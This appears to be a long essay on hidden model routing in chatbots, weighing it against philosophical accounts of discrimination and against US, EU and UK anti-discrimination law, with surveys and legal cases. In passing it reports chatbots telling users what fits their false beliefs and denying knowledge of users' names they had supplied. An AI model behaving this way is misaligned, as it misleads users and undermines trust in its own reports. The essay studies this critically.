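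Beeghly has two objections to defining treatment as an individual as using all the relevant information one can reasonably get. First, someone can meet this standard and still wrong people. A man on a bus passes a gay rights protest and thinks the protesters are degenerates. If he grew up in a closed sect and can't get off the bus, he may have used all the information he could reasonably get, yet he still wrongs them. Second, the definition also applies to cups. Someone who overlooks relevant information about a cup fails to treat it as an individual but does nothing wrong, so the definition doesn't explain why people deserve to be treated as individuals. Lippert-Rasmussen doesn't think that failing to treat someone as an individual is wrong in itself, and explains wrongful discrimination by the harm it does.

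Eidelson (2020), in *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, argues that people, unlike cups, matter as individuals because they are autonomous, meaning they can shape their own lives through their choices. Respecting them requires giving reasonable weight to evidence of those choices when it is relevant and available. For example, a lawyers' association shows disrespect if it rejects an applicant for an old conviction despite obvious evidence of rehabilitation. Predictions should also leave room for people to choose differently in future.

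Eidelson distinguishes this kind of respect from making decisions case by case. The goalkeeper David James praised the football manager Harry Redknapp for treating everyone as an individual, because Redknapp adjusted training to each player. A personalised chatbot can treat people individually in this sense without respecting their choices.

A taste for short answers is hardly a life-defining choice, so by Eidelson's account the brevity case involves little disrespect if the router responds to requests for detail. Political views are more often the product of reflection. If the person who asked about hunting has also argued for gun control, a router that still treats them as a typical hunter ignores the evidence that Eidelson thinks matters.

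The account can also support using group information. Eidelson argues that racial bias can distort the evidence of a college applicant's achievements, so an admissions officer may need to consider race to judge the applicant fairly. Similarly, a provider whose models misread a dialect may need to recognize the dialect to understand what the writer wants.

The man on the bus is also a problem for Eidelson's account. The man has no evidence about the protesters' lives, and he may believe that they freely chose what he condemns. Beeghly concludes that failing to treat people as individuals explains only some wrongful stereotyping, and only by appeal to a deeper value such as respect.

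### Demeaning treatment and lost freedom

In *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008), the legal philosopher Deborah Hellman argues that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people, which means treating them as having lower moral worth. Whether it demeans them depends on its social meaning, not on anyone's motives or hurt feelings. For example, seating pupils by race demeans them because of the history of segregation, while seating them by surname does not.

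The medicine case is the clearest example of demeaning treatment, since the system withholds information about a risk from someone because they seem poorly educated. The brevity case depends on who gets the shorter answers. Giving them to dialect speakers can echo an old prejudice that such speakers are slow, but giving them to people on small screens doesn't. Guessing someone's politics is presumptuous but doesn't usually rank them below others.

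The main difficulty is deciding what a practice means when people disagree about it or, as with a hidden router, never see it. Social meanings can also hinder useful policies. Eidelson describes conventions that make even policies for racial integration seem insulting, although the policies need not involve any deeper disrespect. A provider could cause similar offence by sending people who write in dialect to a model it had trained to understand them better.

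In *The Relevance of Deliberative Freedom*, Moreau is concerned with people's freedom to make decisions without having to treat traits such as their race or sex as a burden. A dialect writer who has to switch to standard English to get a full answer lacks this freedom. So does someone who avoids asking about hunting because the chatbot might infer their politics.

Nobody can have this freedom in every decision. A very tall person has to consider their height when booking a flight, and few would call that a violation of their rights. Moreau claims a right to this freedom only in some circumstances, so the argument depends heavily on which circumstances qualify. The account also fits hidden routing poorly, because users who don't know about the router don't consider their dialect before they write.

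Moreau recognizes two other wrongs that can occur even if the user doesn't know about the router. One is unfairly subordinating some people to others. The other is denying someone a basic good, something they need to be, and be seen as, an equal in their society. A warning about a serious side effect could well be a basic good, unlike a longer recipe.

### Harm to people who are already badly off

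On a different account, discrimination is wrong because of the harm it causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version that gives more weight to harms to people who are already badly off, and that counts small harms which add up over many decisions. One objection is that each person's contribution to the harm may be too small to make a difference. This objection is weaker for routing, because one provider can apply the same rule to millions of people.

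By this account, the medicine case is wrong because the omission could cause serious injury, and someone with little schooling may have fewer other ways to learn of the risk. Whether the brevity case is wrong depends on how much the misrouted users lose and how disadvantaged they are. In the politics case, most of the harm may fall on society, if people hear fewer arguments against their own views.

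The encyclopedia also discusses harmless discrimination. An employer fires a woman because of her sex and convincingly blames her performance. The firing still seems wrong even if she soon finds a better-paid job, nobody learns the real reason, and other women are unaffected. A patient who never suffers the side effect that the chatbot left out could have a similar complaint.

One reply is that a general rule against discrimination prevents more harm than letting people decide case by case, even if some breaches are harmless. This reply suits routing well because a provider chooses a rule in advance and rarely looks at individual cases.

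Others conclude that the employer's disrespect explains the wrong. In Eidelson's version, the employer, without good reason, gives the woman's interests less weight than other people's. A router has no attitudes, so any disrespect has to come from the people who set its goals and thresholds. They could show disrespect without hostility, for example by never checking how often the router misroutes people who write in dialect. But some philosophers, including T. M. Scanlon, deny that the reasons behind an act determine whether it is permissible.

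### Can a well-supported belief wrong someone?

All these accounts mainly concern how people treat each other. Rima Basu argues that a belief alone can wrong someone. Suppose a waiter has statistics suggesting that Black diners tip less, and concludes that a particular Black diner will tip badly. Basu thinks this conclusion wrongs the diner even if the evidence supports it, because people have a claim on what others believe about them as well as on what others do.

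Renée Bolinger argues that the more serious a mistake would be, the more evidence someone needs before accepting a claim, which means relying on it as if it were settled. Assumptions based on race or sex also repeatedly expose members of the same groups to the same mistakes. In the same week, a receptionist, an employer and a chatbot might each assume that someone who writes in dialect wants things kept simple.

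Mudry (2022) discusses the related view that statistics can justify a degree of confidence about someone but not a full belief, and that there are moral reasons to take seriously the possibility that the person is an exception. On this view, statistics could justify a router's estimate of an 80 percent chance that a user prefers brevity, but not saving that preference as a fact, which in effect treats it as a full belief.

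Bolinger's view supports something like the threshold rule for routing, so 80 percent confidence could be enough in the brevity case but not in the medicine case. A provider would also have to consider how often the same people face the same mistake elsewhere, which a threshold based on a single answer leaves out.

Critics doubt that morality needs to change the standards for belief. Georgi Gardiner argues that such beliefs usually fail ordinary standards of evidence, for instance because someone has assumed that what is true of most members of a group is true of this one. Others object that people can't choose their beliefs, so they can't owe it to anyone to believe differently. Basu's view also seems to require people to disregard evidence even when it is good. The dispute matters less for routers than for waiters, because a provider can decide which guesses its system makes, stores and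 uses.

### Moral questions for developers

Jin and colleagues draw on three traditions in moral philosophy to suggest what developers should ask about implicit personalization.

| Tradition | What to ask |
|---|---|
| Consequentialism, which judges acts by their results | Does the tailored answer do more good than the ordinary one? For whom, and over what period? |
| Deontology, which judges acts by duties and rules | Does using the person's background for this purpose break a law or regulation, such as one on privacy or discrimination? |
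| Contractualism, which judges acts by principles that people could agree on | Do people find it acceptable after community-wide discussion? Do users know about it, and have they consented? |

Under consequentialism, they distinguish a user's satisfaction from the benefit to that user, and also count effects on society. They add that developers should ask whether the system stores the background it infers about a user and who could use it later. In their view, a model can go wrong by failing to personalize as well as by personalizing when it shouldn't.

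They apply these ideas to three examples. Adapting an answer to the user's spelling is helpful when someone asks about a football, since a person who writes "colour" probably means a black and white ball, while one who writes "color" may mean a brown one. Writing worse essays for people who use a dialect is harmful. Telling people what fits their existing beliefs has mixed effects, since it may please them now but harm society later.

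To test for this last effect, they told models that a user believed either a true or a false statement, for example that the earth was round or flat, then asked about something else, such as whether vaccination causes autism. GPT-4 answered correctly 89 percent of the time for users who believed the true statement and about 82 percent of the time for users who believed the false one. The models date from 2023, but the politics case involves a similar conflict between pleasing users and informing them.

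The question about deontology is too narrow. Kant and many later deontologists hold that people have duties whether or not a law requires them, so a legal practice can still be disrespectful. Jin and colleagues also don't say what to do when the three traditions disagree, and recommend discussing each application separately.

### What users want chatbots to tailor

In *Personalization Double Binds*, Wang, Beeghly and colleagues asked 1,200 Americans in April and May 2025 what they wanted chatbots to personalize. They recruited equal numbers of Black women, Black men, White women and White men through an online research platform. Each participant considered 20 of 60 possible requests and, whenever they wanted a personalized answer, said whether it should depend on their race, gender, age or other characteristics.

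The share of people who wanted a personalised answer varied widely by request. Sixty-six percent wanted one about what to cook for dinner, but only 21 percent wanted one about a piece of computer code. By subject, the share was 57 percent for travel, 41 percent for health and 31 percent for legal questions. People wanted personalised answers more often for subjective questions (48 percent) than for objective ones (34 percent).

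Fewer people wanted answers to depend on race or gender. The table shows the share of requests for which people wanted this, and how worried they were, on a scale from 0 to 10, about generic and stereotyped answers.

| | Black | White | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Want answers based on race | 16.7% | 11.1% | – | – |
| Want answers based on gender | – | – | 23.0% | 19.9% |
| Worry about generic answers | 6.2 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
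| Worry about stereotyped answers | 6.4 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 3.6 |

Black participants and women were more worried that a model without personalization might give them answers that suit other people better, and also that personalization might stereotype them. Wang and colleagues call this a double bind. Removing all information about identity would address only the second worry.

In a second study, 800 people asked their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts 13 standard questions. Most answers did not differ significantly by race or gender. Both chatbots suggested different haircuts to women and men, and Gemini also suggested different credit cards and neighbourhoods.

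Stating an identity in the prompt produced much larger differences. When Wang and colleagues added "Keep in mind that I am Black" to a request for films, the model behind ChatGPT always recommended *Black Panther*. In the field study, ChatGPT recommended it to one of 400 people. Audits that state a user's identity can therefore greatly exaggerate how differently chatbots treat people in ordinary use.

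The survey provides only indirect evidence about the three cases. Participants said which traits they wanted chatbots to use, not whether a chatbot should be allowed to infer those traits without telling them, and politics and education were not separate options. People who want a personalised health answer don't necessarily want it to leave out a risk. The participants were mostly aged 25 to 44 and probably more used to technology than average.

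### Taste, good intentions, secrecy and correction

Guessing what someone likes is usually less insulting than guessing what they can understand. But a guess that someone likes simple answers can easily become a guess that they couldn't follow a longer one. Even a correct guess about taste would not justify the omission in the medicine case.

*Paternalistic Discrimination* argues that protecting only some people from their own choices is disrespectful even when it benefits them, because it denies their authority over their own good. The article also describes a dilemma: when groups face different risks, protecting everyone equally may mean respecting their authority unequally. Suppose people with less schooling more often misunderstand warnings and stop taking drugs they need. Hiding the warnings from them might prevent some harm, but only they would lose the chance to decide for themselves.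 Explaining the risk to everyone in plain words would avoid much of the conflict.

If routing is hidden, users can't consent to it. Wang and colleagues found that 68 percent of ChatGPT users in their study did not know that it kept a list of memories about them. Even among those whose list was not empty, 55 percent did not know. After looking at their lists, 91 percent said they would keep using the feature, but only 26 percent still wanted it at the end of the study, after seeing personalised answers to the test questions. Agreement in advance may therefore be a poor guide to whether people will accept personalisation once they have seen it. Users also can't reliably find out what the chatbot knows by asking it, since ChatGPT denied knowing users' names 39 percent of the time when they had entered them in the settings.

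Letting users correct a guess helps only if they can notice the mistake. The person in the brevity case can see that an answer is short and ask for more. A slanted political answer may seem right to someone who already agrees with it. In the medicine case, the patient can't ask for a warning they don't know about. Even when correction works, it takes effort that only some users have to make. The dialect writer who likes detail may have to ask for it in every new conversation, while a neighbour who writes the same way but likes short answers gets them without asking.

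## When does United States law forbid it?

A user whom a router has misjudged may have a legal claim in the United States. That depends first on what the chatbot is for, because no federal statute bars every business from discriminating against its customers. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers employment, the Fair Housing Act covers housing, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) covers loans. None of the three covers a question about what to cook, but they still apply when an employer, landlord or lender uses a chatbot to deal with applicants.

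Each statute also has its own list of protected characteristics. Title VII covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, and ECOA adds others, including age and marital status. None of the three lists dialect, schooling or a preference for short answers, so someone who objects to routing usually has to connect their way of writing to a listed trait.

### Accurate statistics are no defence

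Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. It doesn't require hostility, and an accurate generalization about the group doesn't excuse it. The Supreme Court applied this rule to employment in *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978). Women live longer than men on average, so a monthly pension for life costs more for the average woman. The department therefore required women to contribute almost 15 percent more than men for the same monthly pension. Its figures were correct, but the higher contributions still violated Title VII because the law protects individuals. Many women die younger than the average man, and they had paid extra for years of pension they would never collect.

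Phelps's employer, who combined each applicant's test score with the average for their race or sex, would lose for the same reason. A recruitment agency would also lose if its router inferred users' sex and sent women to a model that suggested lower-paid jobs, even if women had chosen such jobs more often in the past. The law is less clear when the guess is wrong, because courts have disagreed about whether someone can sue under Title VII when an employer mistook them for a member of a protected group.

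Some laws do allow decisions based on group averages. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act lets lenders use age in a statistically sound scoring system as long as it doesn't count against elderly applicants, and most states let car insurers charge young drivers more.

Deliberately choosing a proxy for a protected characteristic is also disparate treatment. *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, argues for a narrow reading of credit law but accepts that a lender discriminates intentionally if it picks a neutral-looking characteristic because it seems to correlate with a protected one.

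Intentional discrimination requires more than knowing about a correlation. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a hiring preference for veterans, although nearly all the state's veterans were men, because the state had not adopted it to disadvantage women. *Feeney* was a constitutional case, but courts have used the same idea of intent under other laws. Suppose a bank discovers that its router sends most immigrants to a worse model, and keeps the router unchanged to save money. A court might well find that the bank acted because of the savings and not because of anyone's national origin.

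### Neutral rules with unequal effects

Disparate impact claims don't require intent to discriminate. They began with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which Black employees challenged a power company's requirements for better-paid jobs. De Kervor and Levine recount that the company asked for a high school diploma and aptitude tests, which disproportionately excluded Black workers, though nobody had proved that the company intended this. The Supreme Court ruled for the workers because neither requirement was significantly related to job performance.

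Congress wrote this kind of claim into Title VII in 1991. It has three steps.

1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparity between groups.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with a smaller disparity.

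Raw numbers alone don't satisfy the first step. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery showed that nonwhite workers held most of the cannery jobs and white workers held most of the other jobs. The Supreme Court required them to identify the hiring practice responsible and left them with the burden of disproving the company's justification. In 1991, Congress reversed the rule on the burden but kept the requirement to identify a practice.

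The Fair Housing Act doesn't mention disparate impact, but the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under it in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), a case about whether Texas had concentrated subsidized housing in mostly Black areas. Under the Court's test, a discrimination statute covers disparate impact if its text refers to the consequences of actions and not only to people's state of mind, and if this reading fits the statute's purpose. The Fair Housing Act forbids people to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of a protected characteristic, which the Court read as referring to consequences. The Court also stressed that a plaintiff must show that the policy caused the disparity.

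### Does any law cover a general-purpose chatbot?

People ask general assistants about jobs, homes and loans, but the company that provides the assistant is not their employer, landlord or bank. Kearney and colleagues found that two models suggested lower starting salaries to non-White users. Title VII doesn't cover such advice unless the company is acting as an employer or an employment agency. The Fair Housing Act isn't limited to landlords, but a user who got a short list of neighbourhoods would have to persuade a court that the list made homes unavailable to them.

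Public-accommodation law covers businesses that serve the public. The federal version, Title II of the Civil Rights Act, lists places such as hotels, restaurants and theatres, and doesn't cover sex discrimination. A federal court in Virginia held in *Noah v. AOL Time Warner* (2003) that online chat rooms were not such places. The Americans with Disabilities Act covers more kinds of business, and courts disagree whether it applies to companies that exist only online. If it does, a blind user might have a claim against a provider whose router kept choosing a model that answered in tables.

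Section 1981, which dates from just after the Civil War, gives everyone the same right to make and enforce contracts that white citizens have. It isn't limited to physical places, and someone who accepts a chatbot's terms of service has arguably made a contract. A provider that deliberately gave Black users a worse model could therefore face a claim. But section 1981 covers race and ancestry, not sex, and requires proof of intentional discrimination. Since *Comcast v. National Association of African American-Owned Media* (2020), the person suing must also show that the result would have been different if not for their race. Koul's simulated router, which measured only the length of a question, would be very hard to challenge under section 1981.

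California's Unruh Civil Rights Act is a better fit because it covers "all business establishments of every kind whatsoever". In *White v. Square* (2019), the state's Supreme Court held that someone who visits an online business intending to use it, and finds that its terms exclude them, can sue without signing up. The Act's protected characteristics include primary language and immigration status as well as race, sex and disability. A successful claimant can usually get at least $4,000 per violation, so total damages could be large for a chatbot with millions of users.

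In *Candelore v. Tinder* (2018), a California appeals court applied the Act to a dating app's statistical discrimination. Tinder charged people aged 30 and over $19.99 a month for its premium service and younger people $9.99 or $14.99. It argued that younger users had less to spend. The court held that this could not justify the prices even if it was true on average, because some older people have less money than some younger ones. The Act doesn't list age, but California courts have extended the Act to some characteristics that resemble those listed.

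In *Liapes v. Facebook* (2023), a 48-year-old woman complained that Facebook had withheld life insurance advertisements from her because of her age and sex. Advertisers could choose their audience by both, and she alleged that Facebook's own ad-delivery system used them too. An appeals court let the case go ahead. It held that she had described intentional discrimination and rejected, at that stage, Facebook's defence that federal law protects websites that carry other people's content.

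These cases suggest that a provider takes a risk in California if its router uses sex or age to assign models. A router with a setting for "non-native speaker" would come close to using primary language. But the Unruh Act generally requires intent. In *Harris v. Capital Growth Investors XIV* (1991), the state's Supreme Court rejected a claim against a landlord whose minimum-income rule excluded more women than men. A provider whose router sorts only by message length could rely on that decision, whatever the effect on people who write in a second language. OpenAI's age prediction has a different defence, since California courts accept age limits that serve a strong public policy such as protecting children.

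### A lender's assistant

The three steps are easier to apply in a field that a statute clearly covers. Suppose a bank's website has an assistant that helps customers choose a loan. Its router sends people who write long, fluent messages to a detailed model and people who write short or unidiomatic ones to a brief model. The bank offers two loans, and every customer qualifies for the cheaper one. The cheaper loan takes longer to explain, so the detailed model shows it to 72 percent of its users and the brief model to 12 percent.

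| Customers | Get the detailed model | Get the brief model | See the cheaper loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born in the United States | 80% | 20% | 60% |
| Born abroad | 50% | 50% | 42% |

The first step is to show that a particular practice, here routing by writing style, caused the gap. Each model shows the cheaper loan equally often to both groups, so the whole gap comes from the routing. The case would be harder if fewer customers born abroad qualified for the cheaper loan, because the bank could then blame the gap on their credit records.

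A common test for the size of a gap is the four-fifths rule, from guidelines for employers that federal agencies adopted in 1978. The agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80 percent of the highest group's rate as evidence of a disparate impact. In the example, the ratio is 42/60, or 0.70, so the bank would fail the test. But the agencies wrote the rule for hiring, and courts don't have to follow it even there.

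The rule also doesn't take into account the number of people. If the bank had only 50 customers in each group, a gap this large would occur by chance about 9 percent of the time. With 1,000 in each group, rates of 60 and 54 percent would pass the rule with a ratio of 0.90, although chance would produce such a gap less than 1 percent of the time. The guidelines address both problems, but a firm that checks only the ratio will miss them.

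The result can also depend on whether the bank counts the people who see the cheaper loan or those who don't. Suppose 96 percent of one group and 84 percent of the other see it. The ratio of these rates is 0.88, which passes the four-fifths rule, but members of the second group are four times as likely not to see the loan.

At the second step, the bank has to justify its router. It might say that brief answers help more customers finish their applications. Whether that is enough depends on how strictly a court reads "necessity". Another Justice Department opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), argues that an employer's practice only has to be rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. The bank would probably pass a similar test for lending. Under a stricter test, it would have to explain why a brief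 answer must leave out the cheaper loan.

The bank's case is weakest at the third step. Both models could show every customer the cheapest loan they qualify for. This would add one line to the brief answers, and the router could still match answer length to each customer's preference. The bank could object that this alternative is not equally effective because it earns more from the more expensive loan. A court would then have to decide whether selling expensive loans to people who qualify for cheaper ones is a legitimate purpose.

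Whether a court would consider a disparate impact claim depends on the type of loan. The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages, and the Supreme Court has accepted disparate impact claims under that Act. For a credit card or car loan, the customer has to rely on ECOA or state law, and the federal government now denies that ECOA covers disparate impact.

### What the federal government stopped enforcing

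In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" and directs agencies to give its enforcement low priority. Agencies have since withdrawn from disparate impact enforcement one field at a time.

| Field | Basis for disparate impact claims | Agencies' position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
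| Employment | In Title VII since 1991 | Investigations stopped; 1978 guidelines still in effect in June 2026, but the Justice Department calls them unconstitutional |
| Housing | Supreme Court decision of 2015 | Removal of the housing department's rule proposed, not final in August 2026 |
| Credit | Some lower courts; the Supreme Court has never decided | Removed from the credit rule since July 2026 |
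| Programmes with federal funding | Agency rules under Title VI | Justice Department's rule removed in December 2025; housing department's removal proposed |
| Consumer protection | A theory that the Federal Trade Commission adopted in 2022 | Abandoned in August 2026 |

An executive order or a legal opinion can change what agencies do, but it can't repeal a statute or overrule a court. The law firm Arnall Golden Gregory's *DOJ Concludes Title VII Disparate Impact Liability Is Unconstitutional* makes this point about employment, where private claims remain available unless courts rule otherwise. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) has decided to stop investigating disparate impact. Its one Democratic appointee objected, pointing to the growing use of AI in hiring. A worker has to complain to the EEOC first but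 can sue once it closes the case. Without an investigation, however, the worker has to find the evidence, and an employer's routing records are not easy to get.

In credit, the agencies changed the regulation itself. The Federal Reserve Board had read ECOA to cover disparate impact since 1977. In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which now writes the rule, removed the "effects test" and declared that there is no disparate impact liability under ECOA, according to CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. The change, which took effect on July 21, also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit to focus on statements that show an intent to discriminate. This matters for assistants because a chatbot can discourage people before they apply.

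The Justice Department defends the new reading by comparing statutes. ECOA forbids lenders to "discriminate against" applicants "on the basis of" a protected characteristic, and it has no phrase about consequences like the one in the Fair Housing Act. The Office of Legal Counsel concedes that some lower courts have accepted disparate impact claims under ECOA, but says they relied on legislative history instead of the text. In 2018, the same office advised the CFPB that the broader reading was reasonable. Courts then deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024, so courts will now decide for themselves what ECOA means and owe the CFPB's new view no more deference than its old one.

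On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and an association of community developers sued the CFPB in federal court in Massachusetts over its rule rolling back fair lending protections (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). They want the court to restore the effects test and the wider ban on discouragement, and to lift new limits on loan programmes for disadvantaged groups. It was the second suit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

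The retreat from disparate impact matters most where only an agency could enforce the rule. Title VI forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, which could include a public university's chatbot. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that private people can sue under Title VI only for intentional discrimination. Agencies' own rules still prohibited disparate impact, but once an agency deletes its rule, nobody can bring that claim. The Justice Department deleted its rule in December 2025. In August 2026, the housing department proposed deleting its own Title VI rule and reopened comments on its January proposal to delete its Fair Housing Act rule (HUD, 2026). Even if both proposals become final, tenants and buyers could still rely on *Inclusive Communities*.

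The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had come closest to covering general-purpose chatbots. The FTC Act forbids "unfair" practices, meaning those that cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh. In October 2022, a majority of the commissioners applied this to discrimination for the first time, in a case against a car dealer. One commissioner had wanted to apply it across almost the whole economy. It might have covered hidden routing, since people can't avoid a worse model if they don't know there is another. The *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* now rejects this theory and says that the Act doesn't ban discrimination, intentional or not.

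According to Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement*, the FTC still enforces ECOA against disparate treatment and the FTC Act as a consumer-protection law. A provider that promised every subscriber the same model and then routed some to a cheaper one could presumably still face a deception complaint.

### State law after Colorado's change of course

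Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI in 2024. It would have required developers of high-risk systems and the businesses using them to take care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The state never enforced it. In May 2026, after lobbying by industry and a lawsuit from Elon Musk's company xAI, the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, the new law drops the duty of care and the risk assessments and requires notices instead. It is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI persuades the court to block it.

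The new law applies when an automated system materially influences a decision about a person in fields such as employment, lending, insurance or healthcare. The business must tell people beforehand that it uses such a system. If the outcome is bad for someone, the business must explain the system's role within 30 days, let the person correct wrong data, and let them ask for human review. Worse terms than similar customers get can count as a bad outcome if they limit the person's access to the service.

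A customer who saw only the more expensive loan might therefore learn for the first time that an automated system was involved. But correcting the data wouldn't help much, because the law doesn't require a business to correct a system's predictions or scores, and a guess that someone likes brief answers is a prediction. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 a business usually gets 60 days to fix a violation first.

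The law also excludes language systems that a business uses only to provide information, so a general assistant that gave some users less thorough medical advice would normally fall outside it. Colorado's older discrimination laws still apply. In a suit under them over an automated decision, the court divides liability between the system's developer and the business using it according to fault. A bank that rented its router from an AI company might not be able to pass all of its liability to that company, because the new law voids contract terms that shift liability for a party's own discrimination.

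Illinois, by contrast, will allow disparate impact claims in employment, credit and public accommodations from January 1, 2027, under the Civil Rights Safeguard Act, which the governor signed in July 2026. According to Orrick's *Illinois expands state disparate-impact liability to lending and credit decisions* (2026), a practice with a discriminatory effect is unlawful for loans and credit cards unless it is necessary for a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest that no other practice could serve. The bank in the example would probably lose in Illinois, because both of its models could show the cheaper loan. The public accommodations provision could matter more in the long run. If Illinois courts decide that an online chatbot is a public accommodation, its users could challenge a router's effects without proving intent, which they can't normally do in California.

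Other states have kept their own rules. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states with strict discrimination laws for lenders. According to the *September White Paper* (2026) from AFSA, a lenders' association, New York has reminded lenders that its law still applies, and an effort similar to Illinois's stalled in Delaware. Smith (2026) reports in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* that fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance in September 2026 promising to keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections. A national provider's router could therefore be lawful in some states but not others.

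### The dispute over disparate impact

Critics argue that disparate impact liability pushes firms into the discrimination that the law forbids. Their main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city of New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better and the city feared a lawsuit from the other candidates. The Supreme Court held that discarding the results was disparate treatment, since the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost the lawsuit. The Office of Legal Counsel would therefore allow disparate impact claims only against practices that probably reflect hidden intent to discriminate.

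A second complaint is that nearly every practice affects some group more than others. The FTC quotes the law professor Gail Heriot, who has offered $10,000 to charity for an example of a job qualification that made a difference in a real case and had no disparate impact on any group, and who has not yet had to pay. On this view, regulators can pick almost any firm and accuse it of racism without evidence of a motive.

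The FTC also objects to the statistics. Lenders and chatbots often don't record race, so investigators estimate it from surnames and addresses, with high error rates for minorities. This makes it hard to check whether a router sorts people by race, because the auditor may have to guess their race from the same kinds of cues.

Defenders reply that a test of intent is wrong for software. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *When Machines Discriminate* (2026) argues that few AI systems are designed to discriminate, and that many are too secret or too complex for outsiders to discover how they treat people. The FTC answers that judges have long experience of spotting false excuses. That experience helps against a bank that chose its router to get rid of immigrants, but it doesn't help customers of a bank that only wanted shorter answers, because that bank's explanation is true.

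Racial balancing is also less of a worry for many routers than for promotions, because a provider doesn't have to ration answers the way New Haven had to ration promotions. The bank can show the cheaper loan to everyone without knowing where anyone was born. The critics have a much stronger case against a provider that evens out its error rates by requiring 67 percent confidence before routing one racial group and 80 percent before routing another. In any field where the law forbids disparate treatment, it would forbid those separate thresholds, even if the provider set them to help the group that its router misjudged most often.

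## What do European Union and British law require?

A chatbot that falls outside most American discrimination statutes may still come under European ones. The EU's race equality directive covers goods and services available to the public, and the EU's Court of Justice does not read that scope narrowly. British law protects several more characteristics than the directive, but both use fixed lists that don't include dialect.

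### Direct and indirect discrimination

Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination means using an apparently neutral rule that puts people with the characteristic at a particular disadvantage, without an objective justification. To justify the rule, a firm needs a legitimate aim, and the rule must be appropriate (it helps to achieve the aim) and necessary (nothing less harmful would work).

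Whether discrimination is direct or indirect decides many cases, because a firm can justify indirect discrimination but usually not direct discrimination. Neither requires hostility, and indirect discrimination, like disparate impact in the United States, doesn't require a discriminatory reason.

| Characteristic | EU law on goods and services | British law on services |
|---|---|---|
| Race or ethnic origin | Covered | Covered, including nationality |
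| Sex | Covered, except in media content, advertising and education | Covered |
| Disability, religion or belief, sexual orientation | Not covered, only at work | Covered |
| Age | Not covered, only at work | Covered for adults |
| Dialect, schooling, income | Not covered | Not covered |

In 2008 the European Commission proposed closing most of the gaps in EU discrimination law, but the proposal needs every member state's agreement and has never received it. Some countries protect more characteristics than EU law does. Belgium's list includes language and social origin, and in 2020 the lower house of the French parliament voted to add accent to France's list.

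Britain's Equality Act 2010 covers free and paid services, and forbids giving people a lower-quality service than usual because of a protected characteristic. It requires reasonable adjustments for disabled people, so a blind user whom a router kept sending to a model that answers in tables would have a clearer claim than in the United States. The Act also protects people whom a firm mistakes for members of a protected group. It allows firms to justify direct age discrimination, which would help a firm whose chatbot sometimes mistakes adults for teenagers.

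### Accurate statistics about men and women

On average, men cause more serious car accidents and women live longer, and insurers used to set their prices accordingly. A 2004 directive banned pricing by sex but let countries keep the practice where accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. The Court of Justice of the EU struck down this exemption in *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres* (2011) (*Test-Achats*). The court reasoned that the directive treated men and women as comparable, so an exemption with no time limit contradicted the directive's purpose.

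Advocate General Kokott (2010), who advised the Court in *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others*, gave a broader reason. Statistics can point to indirect discrimination, but the Court had apparently never accepted them alone as a justification for direct discrimination. Life expectancy also depends on work, diet and habits. Insurers used sex as a "substitute criterion" because it was easier to record, which Kokott did not accept as an excuse. Kokott also cited a similar US Supreme Court ruling on pensions. The opinion is not binding, and the Court ruled on a narrower ground.

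The judgment still allows some cues that correlate with sex. In guidelines published later in 2011, the Commission said insurers could charge more for cars with powerful engines, even though men drive more powerful cars on average, because engine size affects the risk in its own right.

Suppose a router infers from a user's Nigerian Pidgin that they are of Nigerian origin, and picks a model that gives brief answers because its records show that Nigerian users like them. On Kokott's reasoning, accurate records would be no defence, because the router uses ethnic origin as a proxy for a taste that the provider could learn directly. If the router responds only to the wording, and the wording predicts the same taste whatever the user's origin, the cue is more like engine size, and the user would have to argue indirect discrimination.

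The user must also show less favourable treatment, which is harder with answers than with prices because someone who likes short answers may lose nothing by getting them. But in a 1989 case about grammar school places for girls, Britain's highest court held that losing a choice people reasonably value is enough. Hidden routing takes away such a choice even when the guess about the user's preference is right.

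### Electricity meters in a Roma district

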